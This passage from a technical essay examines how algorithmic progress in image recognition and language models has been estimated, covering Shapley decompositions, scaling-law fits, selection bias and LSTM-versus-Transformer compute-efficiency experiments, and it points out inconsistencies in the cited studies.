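S is a set of factors that have already changed, s is the number of factors in it, and v is the accuracy after those changes. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i, including the empty set. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S change before i. With three factors, the weight is 1/3 when i changes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two orders in which it changes second. For algorithms, that gives 17.7/3 + 9.0/6 + 18.0/6 + 9.0/3 = 13.4 points.

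### The choice of networks

Averaging over orders gives one answer for each pair of networks, but different pairs give very different answers. Erdil and Besiroglu's results for AlexNet and two later networks, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, are:

| Comparison | Reported reduction in error | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 points | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
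| AlexNet to BiT-L | 24.2 points | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 points | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The error reductions from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 (24.0 points) and from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L (6.6 points) sum to 30.6 points, but comparing AlexNet directly with BiT-L gives a reduction of only 24.2 points.

The original results suggest where the mistake is. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, reported a top-1 error of 19.1 percent for ResNeXt-101, or an accuracy of 80.9 percent. BiT-L, which its designers first trained on a larger collection of images, reached 87.5 percent, according to Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. AlexNet's accuracy is 63.3 percent. (Erdil and Besiroglu call 36.7 percent its accuracy at one point, but that is its error rate.)

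With these figures, the reduction from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 is 17.6 points instead of 24.0, and the two steps add up to 24.2, as they should. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 also looks wrong, since their other comparisons imply about 13.8. These errors don't necessarily affect the percentage shares, which come from the fitted formula.

But even with the corrected reductions, combining the shares from the two steps does not give the shares from the direct comparison. Algorithms contribute 70.6 percent of the 17.6-point reduction in the first step and 24.9 percent of the 6.6-point reduction in the second, or about 14 points in total. That is 58 percent of the overall improvement, compared with 41 percent in the direct comparison. Compute's share is 35 percent when the two steps are combined and 47 percent in the direct comparison, and data's is 7 percent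 and 12 percent.

The exact gap between the two routes is uncertain because a strict test would weight each step by the improvement the formula predicts, and predicted accuracies differ from recorded ones. The routes would agree on algorithms' share only if the first step accounted for about 35 percent of the total improvement, but in the recorded accuracies it accounted for 73 percent.

The share of the 26.1-point improvement credited to algorithms depends on which hypothetical intermediate network is used. If that network has 2020 methods but AlexNet's compute and data, algorithms account for the first 17.7 points, or 68 percent. If it has 2012 methods but the new compute and data, algorithms account for only the last 9.0 points, or 34 percent. The direct comparison gives algorithms 51 percent in both cases because it doesn't use the intermediate network.

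A stepwise comparison averages over the possible orders of changes within each step, but always places the first step's changes before the second's. In image recognition, the step from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 relied mostly on better algorithms and used no additional data, so the stepwise comparison credits algorithms with improvements made while accuracy was low and easy to raise. Compute and data contributed more later, when each further point was harder to gain. The direct comparison also averages over orders in which BiT-L's compute and data come before better algorithms, which leaves less for algorithms to add.

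Measuring accuracy in log-odds does not solve this problem. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the analysis that way, the shares for each pair of models barely changed. For example, algorithms' share from AlexNet to BiT-L fell from 40.8 to 39.9 percent. But adding the two steps in log-odds, again weighted by recorded accuracies, gives algorithms a share of about 54 percent.

Any overall summary therefore depends on which networks it covers. Across 11 pairs, Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms contributed between about 25 and 70 percent, with larger shares in the earlier years. In its summary, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. That split is close to the results for AlexNet and the most recent networks, but in comparisons that start with ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, algorithms contributed 25 to 35 percent.

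### Combinations that nobody trained

Shapley averaging solves the problem of order for a given formula and pair of networks. The analyst must still choose which networks to compare, judge whether the formula is right, and decide which changes to group together as one factor. Economists have studied the grouping problem in other settings.

The formula matters because six of the eight accuracies in the worked example are for networks that nobody has trained. The formula predicts, for example, 77.8 percent accuracy for a network with 2012 methods, 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and 100 times its data.

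The formula assumes that a year of algorithmic progress adds the same amount to C at any compute budget, so it cannot capture improvements that depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy that suggests this assumption is too simple. In 2022, he retrained a neural network from 1989 with modern techniques and cut its error rate by more than half without extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design for image recognition, performed poorly at the old network's compute budget, so some new methods needed a larger scale to help.

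Much of the formula is also uncertain, because quite different sets of coefficients fit the results almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to impose mild limits on the coefficients to avoid unrealistic estimates of the effect of data. They used a constant rate of algorithmic progress because they had too few early networks to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that progress was steady.

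These estimates cover only image classification, up to about 2022. Other tasks progressed at different rates over the same period. Hernandez and Brown estimated that a 2017 Transformer matched the English-to-French translation performance of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of about six months. Forecasters still used the image-recognition rate beyond image recognition. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, used 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5-fold) a year as its baseline for algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues later applied a similar method to language models and estimated a halving time of about eight months.

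## Language models from 2012 to 2023

To measure progress in language models, Ho and colleagues collected results for about 410 models from 226 papers. Each model had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard collections of text: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. Ho and colleagues took most scores from the papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training set. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper.

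### A scaling law that includes the date

They started from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited data. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink at a constant rate with t, the number of years since a reference date:

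L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying the training data D by e^(b/β) and the parameters N by e^(a/α). Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a yearly rate of a/α + b/β.

The fitted values were β = 0.030, b = 0.038, α = 0.083 and a = −0.001. The natural logarithm of effective data grew by 0.038/0.030 = 1.27 a year, and effective parameters barely changed. The two rates sum to about 1.25, which means the required compute halved every 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of the data, the median halving time was 6.1 months.

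This result is a ratio of two small numbers. Doubling the training data lowers the data term by about 2 percent, and a year of progress lowers it by about 4 percent. A small error in β can therefore greatly change the estimated pace.

### Choosing among formulas

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. The versions differed in whether progress acted through parameters, data or both, whether each collection of text had its own coefficients, and whether the exponents could change. For each version, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the loss of the model they had left out.

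The preferred version gives each of the three collections of text its own A and B but uses one rate of progress for all of them. Another version predicted slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.042 instead of 0.047, but it needs two more parameters and produces three separate rates.

Pooling results from the different versions gave a median halving time of 7.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Ho and colleagues round these to about eight months and 2 to 22 months.

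Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. The main analysis counts each training token once, even if the model trained on it many times. Counting repeated passes gave median halving times between 1.7 and 5.8 months, depending on the value assigned to each repeat and how the analysis filled in missing records. Using a fixed performance target, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition, gave halving times of 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, a later model. Each of these last two figures is based on only a few models.

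### How eight months becomes 22,000-fold

At a halving time of 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, which is a gain of about 22,000-fold (2^14.4). The earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues give the same 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023, but 11 years at that pace would give a gain of about 200,000-fold.

Small differences in the halving time compound into enormous differences in the total gain over nine years. A halving time of 22.5 months gives a 28-fold gain, while one of 1.7 months gives a gain of about 10^19. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and note that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in their data. Observing one would require training an early method on a budget that early researchers did not have.

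They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Combined with the gain from algorithms, this means effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, and algorithms account for 42 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. This share is very uncertain because the interval around the halving time is wide. If compute doubles every six months, algorithms' share is 43 percent with a halving time of eight months, 75 percent with two months and 21 percent with 22 months.

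### Shares for pairs of models

Ho and colleagues also used the preferred formula to calculate Shapley values for the fall in perplexity between pairs of models. The earliest model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time. The next is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information for longer. The table gives the percentage of each improvement that the formula credits to algorithms:

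| Starting model | To LSTM (2016) | To Transformer (2018) | To GPT-2 | To GPT-3 | To Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 43.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| LSTM (2016) | – | 17.9 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Transformer (2018) | – | – | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.9 |

Algorithms account for 24 percent of GPT-3's improvement if the comparison starts in 2012 and 7 percent if it starts in 2018. In each case, the rest comes from larger models and larger training sets. The split also depends on which model the comparison ends with. Measured from the 2012 network, algorithms' share is half as large for Gopher, a large model from 2021, as for the LSTM. Measured from the 2018 Transformer, however, their share is more than twice as large for Gopher as for GPT-2.

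Ho and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed between 5 and 40 percent of progress and that this share has declined, probably because spending on compute accelerated. The table cannot show that innovation slowed, because the formula assumes a constant rate of progress. In a separate test, they let the rate change once, at a date they chose, and found that progress was no slower after 2018 than before.

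As with image networks, the shares from the shorter comparisons are inconsistent with the share for the whole route. The direct comparison between the RNN and GPT-3 attributes 24 percent of the progress to algorithms. If the steps from the RNN to the LSTM, then to the Transformer, and then to GPT-3 are sized to match the shorter comparisons in the table, algorithms account for about 19 percent.

All the algorithmic progress in the table comes from more efficient use of data, which could include better data. But in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to more efficient use of parameters. The combined rate of algorithmic progress was more stable.

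### The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. Their best estimate, from data that included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, was a 5.4 percent reduction. Loss falls so slowly with compute in the fitted formula that older designs would need 9.6 times as much compute to match that reduction (90 percent interval: 4.3 to 34.5). On a logarithmic scale, this 9.6-fold gain is 23 percent of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

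The estimate is 9.6 at 10^25 FLOP and 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP, so a thousandfold change in compute hardly affects it. This is partly due to the assumption that the added factor lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues later tested that assumption experimentally and found that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew with compute.

The Chinchilla rule recommends increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion as the training budget grows, while an earlier rule from 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Ho and colleagues calculated the best loss available under the old rule at each budget, then the compute that would be needed to match it under the new rule. The new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022.

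Those figures come from the final paper, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Ho and colleagues gave 1.75-fold and 4-fold in the preprint, and in a summary written at that time they estimated that the rule was equal to 8 to 16 months of progress. At one halving every 7.5 months, the final figures are equal to only two to five months.

The Chinchilla gain is also calculated separately from the 22,000-fold estimate. The main formula takes the number of parameters and the amount of data as given, so when a developer balances them better, the formula counts this algorithmic advance as a gain from scaling compute.

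### When a gain from compute looks like a gain from time

Like the image-recognition formula, this one assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, not on the developer or the scale of training, and the whole estimate relies on that assumption.

It also makes other changes look like algorithmic progress. For example, switching from whole words to pieces of words cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so this switch alone looks like roughly three years of progress. They expect it to appear in their data as a one-time jump around 2018, when the first GPT model came out.

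Compute is harder to separate from the date because it rose throughout the period. Suppose that loss falls with compute at slope s under old methods and at a steeper slope, s + d, under a new one. The new method's advantage then grows with scale. Suppose also that compute grows at a constant rate g, so ln C = ln C₀ + gt. Every model on this trend that uses the new method satisfies both of these equations, where c and c′ are constants:

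ln L = c − (s + d) ln C

ln L = c′ − s ln C − dgt

The first equation describes a single method used with increasing compute, while the second describes algorithms that improve every year. With s = 0.05, d = 0.04 and compute growing 4.1-fold a year (the rate Gundlach and colleagues use), the second equation implies that algorithms improve 3.1-fold a year, even though the method never changes.

Only models that are unusually large or small for their date can provide evidence about which equation is right. Small recent models help, though less than large early models would if any existed.

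One of Ho and colleagues' 15 formulas offers a partial test, because it lets Transformers have different exponents from other models. They also fitted versions with no progress over time, as a baseline. Here are the lowest prediction errors for the four combinations:

| | Same exponents for all models | Separate exponents for Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| No progress over time | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Progress over time | 0.047 | 0.044 |

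According to the paper's text, the preferred formula, in the bottom left cell, predicted better than the versions with different or changing exponents, but the paper's table of errors shows that separate exponents for Transformers did slightly better at every penalty strength. Including the date still reduces the error much more than separating the exponents does, whichever is added first. The Transformer's steeper slope therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole time trend, although the trend could still include other improvements that depend on scale.

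### Developers choose their own budgets

The assumption that all developers are equally efficient causes a different problem. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that developers choose how much compute and training data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in small experiments. Training set size may then be correlated with algorithm quality, which the dataset does not include.

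Whitfill simplifies the formula by ignoring model size and the loss floor, and adds a term q for how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βq

An analyst who cannot observe q will get the wrong values for both coefficients:

fitted β = β(1 + k)

fitted b = b − βkg

Here k is how much q rises with ln D among models of the same date, and g is now the yearly growth of ln D. If developers with better methods use more data, k is positive. The analyst then credits data with some of the gains from algorithms, so the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low. If those developers use less data, k is negative and the estimate is too high.

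Either direction is plausible. Companies with the largest training sets may also have the best engineers, but a company with much better algorithms could release the leading model with less data than its rivals.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and training set sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, and set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The method estimated a rate of 16.5 percent when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

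### A factor of nine

Whitfill judges the size of the real bias by comparing two estimates of β, about 0.37 from experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and about 0.04 from the preprint by Ho and colleagues. The rate of progress is b/β, so using the experimental value would make the estimated rate about nine times lower.

Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about an order of magnitude. The reduction applies to the growth rate. At one-ninth the rate, nine years of progress would give only a threefold gain, far less than the roughly 2,400-fold gain left by dividing the 22,000-fold total by nine.

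Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, and there is good reason to doubt it, because it corrects β but not b, although selection biases both. If selection explained the entire gap between 0.37 and 0.04, k would be −0.89. With the preprint's b of 0.036, the true b would then be 0.036 − 0.33g, which is positive only if training sets grew by less than about 12 percent a year. The simulation results imply that they grew about 2.6-fold a year, so algorithms would have had to get worse over time.

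Other differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. The experimental exponent describes how loss falls toward a floor, but Ho and colleagues' main formula has no floor. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent of a flattening curve look smaller. They got similar exponents when they refit the formula with a floor, but that fit put the floor for WikiText-103 at zero, so it barely tested the effect of including one. Their own explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

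A much smaller bias would still matter. If the true β were 0.06 rather than 0.04, the same formulas would give a yearly gain in data efficiency of about 1.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

### Later corrections

Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but Anson Ho wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that it made little difference to the numbers. Ho gives the study's estimate as 3x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x, and attributes the wider interval to updated data. These limits match halving times of 22 and 2 months. Ho calls the range a 95 percent interval, while the NeurIPS paper calls it a 90 percent interval.

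The preprint's headline interval was much narrower, at 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8x to 5.3x a year. This is partly because it came from the preferred formula alone, while the final headline interval pools several formulas. Ho and colleagues had already shown the uncertainty about the choice of formula in the preprint, where they also reported a pooled interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

In the newsletter, Ho calls the assumption of equal software quality across developers "clearly false" and Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." He also says that statistical methods like his tend to assume no dependence on scale. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because later estimates from benchmark scores also point to rapid progress. His best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x, but that estimate includes gains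 from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

To avoid selection bias, Whitfill recommends using experiments that randomly assign algorithms or compute, or historical cases in which a developer's compute budget changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

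## From LSTMs to Transformers: gains that depend on the reference point

Gundlach and colleagues ran the kind of experiments Whitfill recommended. They trained older and newer language-model designs on the same text over a range of compute budgets, and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' halving time. Most of the gain they could explain comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and the size of that contribution depends on how much compute the models use.

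An LSTM stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token directly to earlier ones. Attention also lets chips process all the tokens of a training text at once. This shortens training time, but counting operations doesn't capture the speedup.

### Three designs on small budgets

The experiments compared a one-layer LSTM, a modern Transformer and a historical Transformer. The historical version was the modern one with four older components put back, including the original Transformer's way of encoding each token's position.

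The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All were trained on C4, a collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. By the standard approximation, the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For each design, the researchers tried eight learning rates at 11 model sizes in short runs, then used the trend to set the rate for the full runs.

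They took the lowest loss that each design reached at each level of compute, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points above 10¹⁶ FLOP:

| Design | Reducible loss at compute C | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 14.3% |
| Historical Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 18.5% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 19.3% |

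The LSTM's curve is flatter than the modern Transformer's, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed six to eight times as much compute as the modern Transformer, depending on the method of comparison. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much. The curves for the two Transformers have nearly the same slope, and the researchers treat the gain from one to the other as independent of scale.

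### Two changes behind most of the gain

Extrapolated to a typical budget for 2023, the results give a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Apart from rounding, this is the product of three factors:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352 |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Improvements that the study treats as independent of scale | 2.6 |

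The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 means the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 11 months. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations could explain such a difference.

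Other versions of the work give larger totals. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues report a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. An earlier version reported a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025. The share from scale-dependent improvements has stayed close to 90 percent across versions.

The researchers calculated the Chinchilla factor without training any models under the 2020 rule. That rule favored large models partly because the experiments behind it used small ones and did not count all of their parameters. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla scaling law describes the true loss and that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly. With 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule prescribes 41 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla formula prescribes 5.2 billion parameters and 323 billion tokens. The predicted losses are 2.23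 and 2.14, respectively, and a model sized by the Chinchilla formula could reach 2.23 with less than a third of the compute.

The study's formula gives these gains at other budgets:

| Budget under the old rule, in FLOP | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so switching gains almost nothing. They diverge again at larger budgets, where the old rule recommends too little data. A developer who already used more data than the old rule recommended would have gained less from the new one. Ho and colleagues' final estimate was also much lower, at 1.6-fold for a model as large as PaLM.

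The Chinchilla factor doesn't change the total either. The experiments used plenty of data for every design, so the historical Transformer's measured advantage already includes the gain from balanced training. Gundlach and colleagues divide that advantage by the calculated Chinchilla gain to estimate the advantage a Transformer would have had if trained under the 2020 rule.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

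When gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models. A standard (dense) Transformer uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much compute per token.

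Suppose that developers train a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but a larger budget each time. The study assumes that the mixture-of-experts design always needs half as much compute as a dense Transformer. Algorithmic progress is then 0 percent a year when measured against dense Transformers, but about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs.

The fitted curves show where the second rate comes from. These values use the study's rounded coefficients and its assumption of a twofold gain:

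| Training budget in FLOP | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 1,400 |
| 10²¹ | 2 | 3,500 |
| 10²² | 2 | 8,500 |
| 10²³ | 2 | 21,000 |

This example includes no inventions after the first year. The last column grows because an LSTM would need more and more compute to match the larger Transformers. It rises about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, the column grows 75 percent a year, somewhat above the published 63 percent. Using the LSTM's budget instead of the Transformer's to set the scale of each comparison gives 49 percent a year.

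A forecaster who uses an LSTM as the reference could therefore record rapid algorithmic progress for years even if nothing improved on current methods. Gundlach and colleagues say this problem lies in the measurement and would exist even if the trend against the old reference were certain to continue.

### Why the steps do not multiply

When gains depend on scale, they may not be transitive. Let f_AB(x) be the gain from method A to method B when A has a budget of x FLOP, so that B matches A's performance with x / f_AB(x) FLOP.

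To get from A to a third method, C, start with A at budget x. The matching budget for B is y = x / f_AB(x), and the matching budget for C is z = y / f_BC(y). The full gain from A to C is x / z, which equals (x / y) × (y / z). In terms of the original budget,

f_AC(x) = f_AB(x) × f_BC(x / f_AB(x)).

The gain from B to C has to be calculated at B's smaller matching budget. Multiplying f_AB(x) by f_BC(x), as if B also had x FLOP, gives the right answer only if that gain is the same at both budgets.

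The three fitted curves provide an example. The gains below do not appear in the paper but follow from its rounded coefficients, with 10²² FLOP as the common budget:

| Comparison | Older method has 10²² FLOP | Newer method has 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to historical Transformer | 219 | 1,286 |
| Historical to modern Transformer | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Product of the two steps | 427 | 2,583 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer directly | 339 | 3,249 |

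In the middle column, the product is 26 percent too high. A historical Transformer needs 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP. At that smaller budget, the modern Transformer's advantage over the historical one is 1.55, and 219 × 1.55 gives the directly calculated value of 339.

The product in the last column is too low. A modern Transformer with 10²² FLOP matches a historical one with 2.01 × 10²² FLOP, and at that larger budget the historical Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 1,617 instead of 1,286.

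Comparing all three designs at the same loss avoids the mismatch. Each gain is then a ratio of the compute that two designs need to reach that loss, and the historical Transformer's compute cancels when the steps multiply. But the analyst now has to choose the loss:

| Loss | LSTM to historical | Historical to modern | LSTM to modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 21.5 | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| 3.4 | 142 | 1.46 | 207 |
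| 2.9 | 632 | 1.78 | 1,124 |
| 2.6 | 2,360 | 2.11 | 4,980 |

Every row is consistent, apart from rounding, but the total gain differs 200-fold between the top and bottom rows. The ratio between the two Transformers also nearly doubles over this range because their slopes differ slightly, although the study treats that step as independent of scale.

### Whose budget the headline figure uses

The study's 2023 budget appears to be about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, since its Chinchilla formula gives 3.7 at that budget. The gain from replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer depends on which of the two is given this budget. An LSTM with this budget reaches a loss of 3.21, which the Transformer matches with about 365 times less compute. The Transformer with this budget reaches a loss of 2.66, and an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match it.

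Gundlach and colleagues define the gain on the older method's budget, but their headline figure seems to use the newer method's budget. The factors 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, close to the gain of about 1,400 that the curves give from the LSTM to the historical Transformer on the Transformer's budget. On the LSTM's budget, the gain is only about 234. Multiplying that by the remaining factor of 2.6 would give a total of roughly 600 instead of 3,360.

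The split between the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule may mix the two conventions. The Chinchilla rule's factor of 3.7 applies when the model under the old rule has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the balanced Transformer has that budget instead, a model under the old rule would need about seven times as much compute to match it, and the LSTM-to-Transformer step would be worth a factor of about 185 rather than 352. The product of the two factors would not change, so the 88 percent share would not change either.

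### How far the curves can stretch

All of these totals rely on long extrapolations. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run in the experiments. The LSTM extrapolation is much longer, because an LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a modern Transformer trained on that budget, which is several hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

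Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. They changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over 11 years. Changing the exponents without holding any measured loss fixed gave totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but it also changed the predicted losses within the range of the experiments, where the data already constrain them.

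The 25 percent change is a test, not an estimate of the likely error. The confidence intervals around the exponents are narrow, at most 0.001 either way, but they measure only how well a straight line fits the points on logarithmic axes. They don't account for whether the line bends at larger scales or whether better settings would have produced a different line. In every version of the test, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain.

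The LSTM may not have been tuned as well as the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM could have a lower loss, a steeper curve or both. In a similar case, researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimizer for adjusting a model's parameters, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

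The team tried to give the LSTM a fair test. They started from a recipe that was among the best before the Transformer. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer ones. But training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, compared with 128-token segments for the Transformers, which may have held the LSTM back. The team also left out LSTM designs from after 2018. The experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage too, because 128-token segments give it little chance to use long passages.

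The Transformer's curve has better support. Its exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found with the same tokenizer and similar data. The original Chinchilla study found 0.154, but with a different tokenizer and different data. Varying the assumed loss floor from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less than varying the slopes did.

The LSTM is also only partly a 2012 system, because it used a modern optimizer and tokenizer and its settings came from a 2017 study. The 3,360-fold total excludes any gains from those advances or from the innovations that produced the LSTM.

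### Sorting improvements by their need for compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Transformer in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mainly by reading published results. They asked whether restrictions on advanced chips could stop language models from improving. They divided algorithmic advances into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear only with large amounts of compute, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale.

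Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer in the compute-dependent group, with a 20- to 50-fold gain. They base the estimate on translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to beat an English-to-German system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold difference. (Sanderson and colleagues mislabel this result as English-to-French.) In English-to-French translation, the larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a combination of several older models that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold difference.

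At those two budgets, the LSTM and historical Transformer curves would give gains of about 92 and 175. The comparison with the translation results is loose because the task is different, the language pair changes between budgets, and the Transformer was compared with translation models stronger than a plain LSTM. Still, both sets of results show a larger gain at the larger budget. They may differ for very small models, since Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

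The group's own experiments are less convincing. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, added one technique at a time, and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model:

| Technique | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
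| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent techniques did less harm in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither helped. The supposedly compute-independent techniques lost much of their value when the model roughly doubled in size, and their combined gain fell by almost half. If that trend continued, they would also depend on scale, but their benefit would shrink as models grew.

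Two of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the reported losses. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model. By the study's definition, a model that ends with a lower loss after the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem to a lesser degree.

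Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, estimates in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain. Multiplying the paper's estimates for individual techniques and taking logarithms gives 86 to 89 percent. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 percent but supports it only weakly, because the estimates come from different models, tasks and budgets, and such gains need not multiply, as the LSTM example showed.

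### Experts that gain with scale

The 0 percent growth rate in the mixture-of-experts example depends on the assumption that using experts gives a twofold gain at every compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from earlier studies and call it an approximation. According to Forethought, later work shows that the gain is probably larger than twofold and grows with compute.

Researchers once thought that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models of six sizes, with up to 512 experts in each routed layer. The experts lowered loss at every size, but by less in larger models. Extrapolating this trend suggests that a sufficiently large dense model would do just as well as a routed one.

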